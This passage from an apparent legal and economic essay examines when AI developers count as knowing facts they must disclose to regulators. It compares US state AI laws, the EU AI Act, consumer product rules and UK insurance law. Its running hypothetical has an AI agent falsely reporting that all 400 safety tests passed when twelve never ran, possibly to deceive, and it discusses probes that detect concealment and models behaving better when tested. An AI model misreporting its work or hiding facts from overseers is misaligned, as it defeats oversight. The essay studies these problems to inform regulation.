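A state can penalise a developer for skipping a check it promised in its framework, but under the reporting clause the developer does not count as knowing what the check would have found. This is almost the reverse of the Insurance Act's reasonable search rule. Suppose the developer promised in its framework that staff would compare every agent's test report with the log. In version A, the developer has broken that promise, yet the deadline for reporting an incident has not started. If the framework never mentioned logs, the developer may not have broken either rule.

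Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" does not require a developer to carry out an assessment, so that obligation has to come from the framework.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the audit and framework requirements begin on January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must assess the developer's internal controls. California's bill originally required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

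The Illinois audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework and transparency rules. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor checks it only indirectly, through the framework's procedures for identifying incidents. An auditor who compared published test results with the underlying records could still find the log in version A. The 72 hours would begin once the auditor told the developer, possibly a year after the tests.

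The EU's search duties are more direct. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For high-risk systems, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to examine a model's activations. The state laws mention model weights, but mainly to deal with theft and tampering. An Illinois auditor might argue that saved activations are among the necessary materials, but an audit of whether a developer followed its own procedures would seldom need them. The strongest basis for such a duty is probably the phrase "state of the art" in Article 55, because its meaning can change as the tools improve. A large developer could also bind itself by promising in its framework to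 examine activations before each release.

### False statements and good faith

Under all three state laws, frontier developers must not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. The same ban covers what a large developer says about how it is following its framework. The laws exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The Assembly committee lists this exception among the changes that narrowed SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws contain the same wording.

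A developer needs both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose that in version A the twelve skipped tests measured whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer's published report states that the model passed all 400. The statement is false, but the developer made it in good faith because nobody there knew that tests had been skipped. It was reasonable if a careful developer would have published the figure without checking the log. A computer could have counted the completed tests in seconds, so the developer's argument is weak. It would be much stronger in version B, where no record contradicted the agent.

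The false-statement rule therefore contains something close to an "ought to know" test, which the reporting triggers lack. The rule covers only what a developer states, so a developer that never says how many tests it ran has made no false statement about the number. But a large developer must still publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before releasing a new model.

The EU rule is narrower in that it covers only information given in response to a request. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model if the provider intentionally or negligently answers such a request with incorrect or misleading information. The negligence standard serves much the same purpose as the reasonableness standard in the state laws.

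### What a manufacturer is treated as knowing

American consumer product law has had more developed rules on knowledge since 1978. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This test is close to the reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois, but the Commission's regulations add rules for deciding what a firm knows.

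Under section 1115.11, reprinted in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Imputed knowledge* (2014), a firm has information once that information reaches an employee, manager or not, who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The Commission also treats the firm as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to check "complaints or other representations", including what a reasonably prompt investigation would have shown.

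Under section 1115.14, information should normally take no more than five working days to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. A firm that is unsure whether it has to report may investigate, normally for up to ten working days. After that, the Commission treats the firm as having all the information a diligent investigation would have produced, whether or not it investigated. Once the firm has reportable information, it must report within 24 hours. The firm therefore has time to work out what an ambiguous complaint means, but it cannot get more time by investigating slowly.

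The civil penalty for "knowing" violations uses the same idea. The definition quoted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2013) includes knowledge that a reasonable person would have obtained by taking due care, so a firm can "knowingly" fail to report a defect that nobody there had recognised.

In version A, the agent's claim of 400 passes looks like a representation that a developer using due care would have checked. The regulation was written for complaints from people, though, and a developer could argue that a program's output is not a representation by anyone. Even if that argument succeeded, the general standard of what a reasonable person would know might cover the log.

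New York could try to copy this approach. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Department of Financial Services can make any rules needed to implement the RAISE Act, whereas the California agency has no comparably broad power. A New York rule might allow ten days for an investigation and then treat the developer as having learned what a diligent investigation would have shown. A developer could object that "learning facts" means actually learning them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule is less open to this objection because Congress included presumed knowledge in the statute's definition of "knowing".

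### The triggers applied to version A

The table assumes that the missing tests were reportable under each law and that no human has read the log.

| Law | What starts the clock | Kind of condition | Has it started? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering the incident (15 days) | Actual knowledge | No |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief (72 hours) | Actual knowledge or reason to know | No |
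| Illinois SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief (72 hours) | Reason to know | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of the incident (normally up to 15 days) | Actual knowledge | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement (2 to 15 days) | Actual knowledge, plus a duty to keep track of incidents | No, but failing to look may itself be a breach |
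| US consumer product rules | Having reportable information, including what due care would have found (24 hours) | Duty to search | Probably |

If an engineer then opens the log, when the developer must report depends on the state. The engineer learns that the agent's report was false, but not whether the agent was deceiving anyone, and only deception would make this a critical safety incident. A California developer could argue that it has discovered only a discrepancy, and will not have discovered an incident until it works out why the agent reported 400 passes. In New York or Illinois, the developer would have to report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that the agent was deceptive, even if it was still investigating.

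## Whether a duty tied to knowledge discourages looking

A developer that expected bad news could prevent the reporting deadlines in the US state laws from starting by not opening the log in version A, or by never building the tools to examine what its agent registered. Any duty limited to actual knowledge has this weakness, and lawyers and economists have argued since the 1970s about how serious it is.

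### Paying for information and then giving it away

Kronman's *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978) offers an influential theory of when people may keep quiet. According to Krawiec and Zeiler's *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* (2005), Kronman thought the law lets people withhold information they spent time and effort acquiring, as a reward for that work. An oil company, for example, would have little reason to survey a farmer's land if it had to tell the farmer about the oil before buying. Someone who learns a fact by chance needs no such reward, so making them disclose it does not discourage searching.

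Courts don't seem to follow this theory. Krawiec and Zeiler analysed 466 decisions spanning more than two hundred years and found that courts were no more likely to require disclosure of casually acquired information than of information someone had deliberately sought. They were significantly more likely to require it only when the information was casually acquired and the parties also had unequal access to it.

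The theory still helps explain incentives, but it fits buyers better than sellers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, while buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. An oil company that reveals its find before buying a farmer's land loses most of the profit to the farmer, whereas a seller with good news can charge more. An AI developer is like a seller because the information concerns its own product, so it cannot easily use the oil company's argument for staying silent.

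### One product and one test

Suppose a sound product is worth 100 to buyers and a defective one is worth 40. One in ten is defective, and nobody can tell which without a test that costs the seller 1. Buyers will pay 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 for an untested product. The table shows what the seller can expect to receive after costs.

| Situation | Without testing | With testing | Does the seller test? |
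|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose every result | 94 | 93 | No |
| May stay silent, and buyers do not suspect a test | 94 | 98.4 | Yes |
| May stay silent, and buyers expect a test | 40 | 93 | Yes |
| Must disclose, but can repair a defect for 20 | 94 | 97 | Yes |
| Must disclose, with an expected penalty of 2 for not testing | 92 | 93 | Yes |

In the first row, testing raises the price to 100 nine times in ten and lowers it to 40 once. The average is still 94, so a seller who pays for the test gains nothing. Even if the test were free, the seller would get 94 on average with or without it and have no reason to run it, so the cost of the test is not the only thing that matters. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies free testing.

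If sellers can hide bad results, they have a reason to test. A seller with a good result shows it and collects 100, while a seller with a bad result says nothing and collects 94. Buyers eventually notice that sellers with good results always show them. Once buyers expect every seller to test, they treat silence as proof of a defect and pay only 40. Every seller then has to test and ends up with 93 on average, which is less than if nobody had tested. This is a simple case of Shavell's finding that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation.

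The result is different if the test is expensive for some sellers. Suppose it costs 20 instead of 1 for half of 1,000 sellers. The other 500 test their products, and about 50 of them find a defect and keep quiet. Buyers cannot distinguish these 50 from the 500 who never tested, so they pay about 89 for any product whose seller is silent. The 50 get 89 for products worth 40, and the honest sellers who did not test get 89 for products worth 94 on average.

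Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this more generally in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, customers differ in how much they want the product, so learning about its risk changes who should buy it. A firm that must disclose everything still gains from testing, but usually less than society does. With a straight-line demand curve, it gains exactly half as much. A test worth 200 to society is then worth 100 to the firm, which will not run it if it costs 150.

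Letting a firm stay silent about its test results makes testing more valuable to it, so more good news reaches customers, but the firm hides the bad news. Polinsky and Shavell showed that either allowing silence or requiring disclosure can be better overall, and they found no simple condition that determines which. For a safety regulator, the argument for allowing silence is fairly weak, because the information this produces is mostly good news and the regulator mainly needs the bad news.

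Whether the seller can repair a defect affects the result more than the choice of disclosure rule does. If a repair costs 20, the one product in ten that fails the test is worth 80 to the seller instead of 40, and testing pays even though the seller has to disclose everything. Testing pays as long as the repair costs less than 50.

The last row adds a penalty for not testing. If the authorities catch one in five sellers who skip the test and fine them 10, skipping it costs a seller 2 on average in fines, which is more than the test costs. Compensation alone would not have the same effect. Suppose a seller who skipped the test must pay the buyer 60 whenever the product proves defective. Buyers will pay 100 because they know they are protected. The seller then pays out 6 on average and keeps 94, as before.

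### Sellers who already suspect a problem

So far, the seller and the buyer have known equally little before the test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) considers sellers who know more. Its example is a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out whether there is, and the owner or a buyer could then fix the damage.

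Suppose one of our sellers privately thinks there is a 50% chance of a defect, while buyers still pay 94 for an untested product. Testing, and repairing if necessary, would bring in 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 − 1 = 89, so this seller prefers not to test. Yet testing would raise the product's expected value from 70 to 89, far more than it would for an ordinary seller. With these numbers, any seller who puts the chance of a defect above 25% avoids the test.

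If buyers understood this, they would pay less for untested products, and in a market this simple the price would fall until even sellers who suspected a problem tested. Bar-Gill and Porat found that in their model this correction can be incomplete. Sellers of better goods test to stand out, sometimes wastefully, while sellers of worse goods don't test when they should.

### Why AI developers are different

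All of this depends on buyers knowing that tests exist. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a firm is less likely to disclose bad effects when more of its customers are unaware that such effects are possible. Even people who understand the situation can be too trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which participants disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. The recipients did not always infer that withheld information was unfavourable.

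Most customers of an AI developer have never heard of a probe, so they won't think less of a model because its developer has not published probe results. A regulator is better informed and can ask questions, but if a developer has said nothing about a particular fault, the regulator cannot easily tell whether the developer looked and found something, looked and found nothing, or did not look.

The example also assumes that test results are correct and honestly reported. In the test-log case, the developer honestly passes on a false result. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. A reported pass is therefore weaker evidence that the product is sound than in the example, where a pass guarantees it.

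The most important assumption is that nobody outside the sale gets hurt. Suppose each defective product also does 200 of damage to passers-by. Selling everything untested then leaves society with 94 − 20 = 74 per product, while testing everything and scrapping the defective ones leaves 90 − 1 = 89. The seller would still prefer to sell untested, for 94 rather than 89, and the buyers have no reason to object. The catastrophes that the US state laws cover would mostly harm people outside the sale.

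Liability for harm could in principle make the developer bear those costs. Polinsky and Shavell found that if firms pay for all the harm their products cause, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory, because customers know they will be compensated. This finding is of little help when the harm is larger than the developer could pay for.

Their model also assumes that the state can, at least sometimes, find out what a firm knows. They point out that the state, unlike private auditors, can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. In version A, a subpoena would produce the log. In version B, it might produce saved activations, but there is no engineer to question because nobody at the developer knows about the skipped tests.

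### Rane's paradox

Rane makes a similar argument about AI in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. Ordinary people are bad at predicting harmful AI behaviour because they expect a system that talks like a person to think like one. The companies that build the systems could predict much more of it if they investigated, but Rane argues that they have the least incentive to. One of Rane's examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because its software did not account for jaywalking. A pedestrian could not have been expected to foresee that, but Rane thinks internal tests would reveal such a fault long before a car reached the road.

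Liability law can further discourage developers from looking for risks. Liability often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, so a developer that tests thoroughly creates evidence that it could have foreseen what went wrong. A developer that tests less can more easily argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

However, Rane understates how much developers do. It is no longer true that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no testing of how their systems could go wrong. Anthropic has published findings from its pre-release checks, including unflattering ones, and the state laws now require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Developers also have commercial reasons to look for faults that customers would notice.

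The paradox seems most serious when the suspected problem would be hard to repair. In the test-log case, a developer that suspected the gap would only have to fix a configuration file and rerun twelve tests, so it would gain little by not checking. If it suspected instead that its agent was deliberately deceiving it, it might have to retrain the model, with no guarantee of success, and delay the release. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to avoid the kind of finding that a regulator most wants to hear about.

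### Making it worthwhile to look

A duty to search addresses the problem most directly, because a developer can no longer reduce what it has to disclose by looking less. But the compensation example suggests that the duty needs a real penalty for breach, and someone has to decide what the search must include.

Regulators usually know less about the product than the firm does, so the tests they require can be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. A firm can therefore pass every required test without learning about a serious fault. But if sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, according to the economics paper *Test Design*. A developer could similarly meet a vague duty by asking its agent "Did all the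 tests run?" and filing the answer.

Better tools may also discourage developers from keeping records. Suppose a developer questions its agent carefully in 2026, finds nothing, and saves the activations. Two years later, a cheap new probe finds the skipped tests in an afternoon. A tribunal should judge the original search by the tools available at the time, but that will be hard once it knows what the probe found and how easily. A cautious developer might delete its activations to avoid this risk, since later tools can only reveal more from them. A search duty for AI therefore probably needs a rule about how long to keep records and a clear statement that later tools do not make an earlier search unreasonable.

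Blind-eye rules, which treat a deliberately unconfirmed suspicion as knowledge, target sellers like the one with the 50% suspicion. They don't require a list of tests. However, they apply only if somebody had a specific suspicion and a tribunal can establish that they did, so they don't cover a developer that never looks closely enough to become suspicious. They may also discourage employees from putting their worries in writing.

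Increasing the penalty for hiding known results could reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of being caught went up, the seller disclosed less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more, which makes silence more profitable. The effect may not apply to fines paid to a regulator, because the buyers would not receive the money.

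Another approach protects developers that test and report what they find. Under Rane's proposal, courts would presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable unless the developer shows otherwise. A developer could do so by publishing detailed behavioural tests, having independent parties test the model on realistic uses, and making the data and code available for checking. Developers that did this would face less risk of being sued. Rane would also allow safe harbours, which are guarantees against liability, but only in "extraordinary or low-risk cases".

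That restriction is understandable, but it withholds protection where developers are most reluctant to look. In the example, an ordinary seller who cannot repair a defect needs a reward of just over 1 to test. The seller with the 50% suspicion would need more than 25, because it earns an average of 69 if it tests and 94 if it stays ignorant. Protection strong enough to persuade the developer of a dangerous model to test might therefore excuse it from paying for serious harm, and would weaken its reason to build a safer model. Protection also cannot stop customers from leaving when they read the report.

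As a compromise, a regulator could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence of a reporting breach, while leaving the developer liable for any harm and obliged to fix the fault. Bar-Gill and Porat proposed a comparable rule for sales, in which the seller must disclose bad news, but only after the contract is concluded. The seller keeps the price and so has less reason to avoid testing, and the buyer still learns about the problem in time to deal with it. For a dangerous model, though, a regulator would need to know before release.

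Outside testers avoid the incentive problem because they do not lose money when they find a fault. However, they need access to the model's internals and the developer's logs, and their testing can make others less careful. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) found that when a regulator tests products, competitors do less testing of their own, and firms may make less effort to comply. It concluded that relying on competitors works well in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high-quality products. That description fits the leading AI developers fairly well, but a competitor could not test a model that a rival keeps for internal work, and it would not see the log of the twelve skipped tests.

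## Disclosing uncertain findings, and what the recipient already knows

A developer that searches may find something it cannot interpret. If a probe scores the run in version B of the test-log case at 0.93, the developer still does not know that twelve tests never ran, but the regulator would probably want to know the score. British insurance law has a rule that suits this situation quite well.

### Saying enough to prompt a question

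A business can satisfy its disclosure duty under section 3(4) of the *Insurance Act 2015* by disclosing every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. Failing that, it can give enough information to "put a prudent insurer on notice" that it should ask more. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted to stop insurers from asking nothing until a claim arrives and then looking for omissions.

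The Commissions used their valve maker example to show how much disclosure is enough. A company that describes its products only as "valves" has not given notice that some of them go into petrol storage sites. Describing them as "specialist valves" might be enough. If the company lists its three main clients, all in the petrochemical industry, it has complied, because a prudent insurer would ask what happens when a valve fails.

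A developer can treat a probe result in the same way and report it without claiming to know what it means. For version B, the notice might read:

> A probe trained to detect skipped safety tests scored this run 0.93, above our alarm level of 0.80. We have not established whether all 400 tests ran. On runs where we already knew whether tests had been skipped, the probe caught 90% of omissions and wrongly flagged 5% of complete runs.

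The regulator can use the first sentence to decide what to ask about and the second to judge how seriously to take the flag, although that also depends on how common omissions are. The developer actually knows everything stated in the notice. Under section 7(2), a "circumstance" includes information the insured has received, so the probe result is probably a material circumstance in its own right. The notice discloses that result and alerts the regulator to the gap that may lie behind it.

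A vaguer notice, such as "our monitoring occasionally produces anomalies", would be closer to the "valves" example. The Commissions quoted Lord Justice Rix's remark in a 2004 appeal that "mere possibilities" do not put a careful underwriter on inquiry.

The Commissions expected courts to accept a notice only from an insured that had tried to meet the main duty. They did not think courts would help an insured that deliberately said little and hoped not to be asked questions. In version A, the developer could check the log, so sending a notice about a worrying score instead would look evasive.

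The notice must also prompt enquiries that could reveal the missing fact. In version B, the developer may have no better answer when the regulator asks. However, the Act refers only to enquiries made "for the purpose of" revealing material circumstances, so a developer could argue that a notice is enough even if the enquiries are inconclusive.

### Facts and honest beliefs

Section 3(3)(c) covers what a business states rather than what it leaves out. A material statement of fact must be "substantially correct", meaning that a prudent insurer would not consider the difference from the truth material. A statement of expectation or belief only has to be made in good faith. Both rules come from section 20 of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*.

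The rule about facts has no knowledge condition, so a business that states something false as a fact is in breach even if it could not have discovered the error. Courts soften this rule when they decide which statements are factual. According to the Commissions, they are heavily influenced by whether the policyholder knew or should have known about the matter. In two cases from the 1810s, courts treated brokers' statements about the position of ships as beliefs, because the brokers could not have known where the ships were. A later court treated a statement about fire hydrants as a fact, even though it began "we have been informed", because the policyholder should have known whether the hydrants existed.

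"All 400 tests passed" is therefore probably a statement of fact in version A, and adding "our agent reports that" may not change this. In version B, the developer has a better argument that it was only expressing a belief, as long as no reasonable search would have revealed the gap. The Commissions took a similar view of a business that says it employs no one with a criminal conviction, when one employee has a foreign conviction and lied about it.

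The leading case on honest belief is *Economides v Commercial Union* (1998), which Casemine's *Economides v. Commercial Union Assurance Co Plc* summarises. In October 1991, burglars took about £31,000 worth of property from a young man's flat in north London. He had told his insurers that replacing everything in the flat would cost £16,000, a figure he got from his father, a retired senior police officer. The true figure was nearer £40,000. His parents had moved in the year before and brought valuables from Cyprus.

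The Court of Appeal rejected the insurers' argument that anyone who states a belief also implies that they have reasonable grounds for it. The son's honest belief in the figure was enough, so he did not have to pay for a professional valuation. If insurers wanted a higher standard, they had to say so in their forms. In *Zeller v British Caymanian Insurance Company Ltd* (2008), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, also treated an applicant's duty as one of honesty.

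The same rule is less certain to apply to businesses. *Economides* concerned a private householder, and Mondaq's *Insurance Law Quarterly Spring 2006 Where Are We Now With Valuation* (2006) described the position on commercial property as "extremely unclear" after a 2005 decision. But the Commissions cited *Economides* in 2014 to explain what good faith would mean in the new Act, so honesty is probably enough for businesses too. They also quoted one of the judges, who warned that a lack of reasonable grounds may be evidence that a belief was not honest.

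A business that states something as fact cannot later defend it as a belief. Pinsent Masons reports a case in which an insured argued that its letter about some work expressed an honest expectation. The judge held that the underwriter was justified in reading the letter to mean that the work was already under way, which was untrue.

### "Our audit found no concealment"

Suppose the developer writes in its safety statement, "our audit found no concealment". Read literally, this is a claim about the audit, and it is true if the audit took place and found nothing. If a probe flagged the run and a reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm, the sentence is at best incomplete. A regulator might also take it to mean that the agent concealed nothing, which is closer to a belief because nobody can check it directly.

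The regulator might also assume that the audit was thorough enough for a clean result to be evidence that there is no problem. A similar assumption applies in land sales. *Disclosure Duties*, from legalguide.ie, quotes the English judgment *Sindall v Cambridgeshire* on this point. A seller who says they are not aware of a defect in their title (their legal right to the land) also implies that they have taken reasonable steps to find out.

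The court in *Economides* declined to apply an earlier case with similar reasoning, because the earlier case concerned a statement made with solicitors' advice rather than by a layman. A developer with its own audit team is much more like the seller who had that advice than the young man in the flat. A tribunal not bound by the Insurance Act might well decide that "found no concealment" implies that the audit was reasonable.

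Under the Act, a good-faith belief would probably be enough, but the developer would still have a separate duty to disclose material facts. If the developer knew that its audit methods found only a fifth of planted secrets, a careful regulator would want that figure. It could avoid most of the argument by stating which methods it used, how many runs it examined and how often each method missed a known omission.

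### What the discloser need not volunteer

Section 3(5) lists circumstances that a business does not have to disclose unless the insurer asks. These include anything that reduces the risk, so a developer following this rule could leave out extra safety tests that its model had passed. They also include anything on which the insurer "waives information". The Commissions noted that an insurer who asks limited questions on a form may waive information outside them. A regulator that asks on its form only how many tests a model passed could therefore weaken any later complaint that it wasn't told about skipped tests.

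The other exceptions cover what the insurer knows, ought to know or is presumed to know. Section 5 defines each of these, and the table's last column applies the definitions to a regulator.

| Grade | What it covers for an insurer | Equivalent for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | What the people deciding whether to take the risk know | The officer reviewing the safety statement has read the log |
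| Ought to know | What a colleague or agent knows and should have passed on, or what the insurer holds and the decision-makers can readily get | An inspector noticed the gap and should have told the officer, or the log is in the officer's case file |
| Presumed to know | Common knowledge, and what an insurer in that line of business should know | AI agents sometimes misreport their work |

A developer would therefore not have to explain that agents in general can be unreliable, but it would have to disclose a known problem with this agent's report.

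These rules require less of the insurer than section 4 requires of the insured. What the insurer's board knows does not count unless the board takes part in the decision, and the insurer does not have to search other organisations' records. The Commissions said that under the old law the policyholder had to prove that the insurer already had the knowledge.

The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) make clear that the exceptions also do not excuse false statements. In version A, the developer could not defend its claim of 400 passes merely by showing that the regulator had a copy of the log. But a recipient who actually knew the truth would struggle to show that the claim affected its decision.

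### When information is readily available to a regulator

Before the Act, courts were reluctant to treat insurers as knowing what was in their own files. In *Mahli v Abbey Life*, a man took out life insurance in 1984 without disclosing his alcoholism and malaria. The insurer learned about both in 1986, when he applied for a second policy, but it kept accepting premiums for the first. The majority of the Court of Appeal held that the insurer did not have constructive knowledge of the original non-disclosure, partly because underwriters were too busy to check earlier policies. Lord Justice McCowan dissented because he could not see why the insurer did not know in 1986 about information in its systems that it used in 1988 to reject the policy.

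The Commissions thought that decisions like this encouraged underwriters to be passive. According to the Explanatory Notes, an underwriter should now make a reasonable effort to search the insurer's own records. But the Commissions accepted that the claims department's records may not be readily available to an underwriter who has no electronic access to them.

For a regulator, a labelled log in the reviewing officer's case file would probably be readily available. A log on the developer's server would not be, even if the officer had a password, because the regulator does not hold it. The Commissions added the words "held by the insurer" after insurers worried that everything on the internet might otherwise count as readily available to them. Access to the model is an even weaker case, because it only lets the regulator produce information it does not yet have.

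The knowledge of other staff is harder to classify. A surveyor who inspects a building for an insurer should report back to the underwriter, and an evaluator who inspects a model for a regulator is in much the same position. The Commissions doubted that a loss adjuster who noticed a thatched roof while handling a claim would have to tell the underwriter. The Explanatory Notes seem to go further, listing information held by the claims department among the things an insurer ought to know. A regulator's incident team might therefore have to pass on what it learns to the officers who review safety statements.

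An officer may have saved activations in the case file and still be unable to learn anything from them. If a model has 80 layers and produces 8,192 activations per layer for each token, a transcript of 10,000 tokens gives about 6.6 billion numbers. A regulator that lacks a tested probe, or staff who can use one, has the file, but the information about the skipped tests is not readily available to it in any useful sense.

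The exceptions exist because a recipient does not need to be told what it already knows. A developer that has run a probe and seen a score of 0.93 knows something that a regulator with only the raw numbers does not, even if the developer says it has handed over everything it has. Treating the regulator as knowing the score would also discourage regulators from asking for access, because each file they accepted would reduce what the developer had to tell them. The developer would have a much stronger argument against having to disclose the score if the regulator had run its own probe and an officer had read the result.

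### AI readers and the rule against burying facts

Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?*, published in July 2026, argues that AI could expand what insurers are taken to know. If standard underwriting software routinely searches company filings, satellite images, news and social media, an insurer may be unable to claim ignorance of what that software would have found. This is a law firm's view, and no court has tested it.

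The argument is hard to fit into section 5. Information on the internet is not "held by the insurer", so the policyholder would have to rely on what insurers are presumed to know. The Commissions' example of such presumed knowledge was that plastics manufacturing has a higher injury rate than other industries, which is a fact about an industry rather than one policyholder. The argument is more convincing for an insurer's own records, because AI can search old systems that staff could not easily search in 2014.

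Bednarz and Manwaring (2021) make a similar argument about Australian consumer insurance in *Keeping the (Good) Faith*. They think insurers with digital information systems should not easily be able to plead ignorance, but note that AI tools often infer only probabilities. In *Kelly v New Zealand Insurance*, which they discuss, an insurer had a report mentioning several expensive items in a customer's house, but the court still considered that only the customer knew exactly what was there and what it was worth. In the same way, a regulator whose software flags a developer's test results as suspicious does not necessarily know that twelve tests are missing.

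Browne Jacobson also suggests that AI may change what counts as "reasonably clear and accessible" under section 3(3)(b). The requirement is meant to stop businesses from sending insurers masses of unsorted documents. If prudent insurers use software that can find an important sentence in thousands of pages, a court might accept a submission that would overwhelm a human reader. An insurer whose software was out of date, or missed the sentence, could then find it harder to complain about the submission.

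This is partly right, because the Commissions did not object to large amounts of information as such. They wanted businesses to structure, index and signpost it. But they also relied on *CTI v Oceanus*, which held in 1984 that an underwriter can expect a fair summary and assume the files behind it contain nothing unusual. A developer that reports 400 passes on the first page and attaches a log showing 388 has not given a fair summary, however good the regulator's software is.

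The developer can use the same software and understands its own files better than the regulator does. If AI makes the gap easy for a regulator to find, the developer can easily find it too, which strengthens the case that a reasonable search should have revealed it.

Developers could also overwhelm a regulator with notices. Most of a probe's flags can be false, so sending a separate notice for each would make the few that matter hard to find. A developer should first run the quick checks, then send the unresolved cases in one indexed list with the most serious at the top.

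## Four ways to write the knowledge condition for AI, tested on one case

A legislature could settle many of these questions in advance by writing a knowledge condition with AI in mind. The four hypothetical clauses below show how different the results could be. Each would form part of a duty on AI developers to tell a regulator about material facts. A company could use similar wording for what its own systems must report to their overseers.

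In both versions of the test-log case, the developer has told the regulator that its model passed all 400 tests, but twelve of them did not run. Assume that this gap is material. Under any of the clauses, the regulator must first prove that the twelve tests did not run. In version A, the log proves it. For version B, assume that an investigator later finds the faulty configuration file, and that rerunning the tests with it skips the same twelve.

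### Clause 1: what named people know

> A developer must disclose every material fact known to its chief executive, its head of safety or anyone who helped prepare the safety statement. Someone who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids checking it counts as knowing it.

Nobody on this list has read the log or examined the activations, so the developer is not in breach in either version. But the developer would be in breach in both versions if the head of safety had thought 400 passes looked wrong and told a colleague to leave the matter alone. Version B is included because the second sentence, unlike section 6(1) of the Insurance Act, does not require that checking would have given an answer.

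The regulator would have to prove what a particular person knew or suspected, mainly from emails, meeting notes and testimony. Courts have long experience of this, and they would rarely blame a developer for something it could not have known. The people on the list need only pass on what they know. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give the best general defence of rules like this one. A rule that depends on what someone actually thought protects people's liberty and avoids deterring innocent conduct along with guilty conduct. Clause 1 therefore suits penalties against individuals, especially criminal ones.

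It works badly when a model conceals information. If the developer asks whether all 400 tests ran and the agent falsely reports that they did, the developer still doesn't know that some were skipped and so has nothing to disclose. A developer could also reduce its duty by giving more work to agents and reading less of what they produce.

### Clause 2: what the AI system registered

> A developer must disclose every fact covered by Clause 1. It must also disclose any other material fact if the regulator shows that an AI system registered it as true while working on the tests or the safety statement, even if the system concealed it.

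Under Clause 1, a developer is treated as knowing less if an AI agent, rather than a person, helps to prepare its statement. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. O'Keefe (2025), who proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, calls a similar gap "manifestly unjust". Clause 2 closes the gap but leaves the duty with the developer.

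The difficulty is proving what an AI system knew. O'Keefe suggests several ways to do this. A tribunal could presume that the system knew everything in its input, or rely on the system's written reasoning or on interpretability research. It could also weigh all of this evidence together, as Diamantis has proposed for determining what a company intended.

The presumption about inputs would be the easiest to apply. In version A, the developer would be in breach if the test software had sent the log to the agent. But an agent may not register everything in its input, so under this presumption a breach would depend on what the agent had the chance to register rather than what it did register.

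Without the presumption, the regulator would find knowledge no easier to prove in version A than in version B, because the log does not show that the agent noticed the gap. The regulator would need other evidence in both versions, such as written reasoning that mentions the gap. In version B, a probe score of 0.93 would help but would probably not be enough alone.

Tribunals might also disagree about what "registered" means. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes a poll on two approaches to mental states. One tries to establish what a mind actually contains, while the other attributes whatever state best explains the behaviour. Participants split evenly on which approach suits humans, but most preferred some form of the second for AI, though many doubted that AI systems have mental states. A legislature that adopted Clause 2 would therefore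 need to define "registered", perhaps by requiring evidence that the information affected what the system did.

Under Clause 2, a false denial from the agent would not excuse the developer. But if the agent hid the fact from every available method, the regulator could not prove its case. The clause also discourages developers from keeping evidence, because saved activations can only help the regulator establish a breach. Developers would have the same reason not to install a "thought logging" system, which O'Keefe mentions as a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers to record an AI system's beliefs and goals over time.

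Developers would also benefit from agents that fail to register bad news. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with rules that require AI systems to say only what they believe. If training rewards a system both for making a false statement and for believing what it says, the system may come to believe the falsehood, which the paper calls "strategic delusion".

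### Clause 3: what a listed search would have revealed

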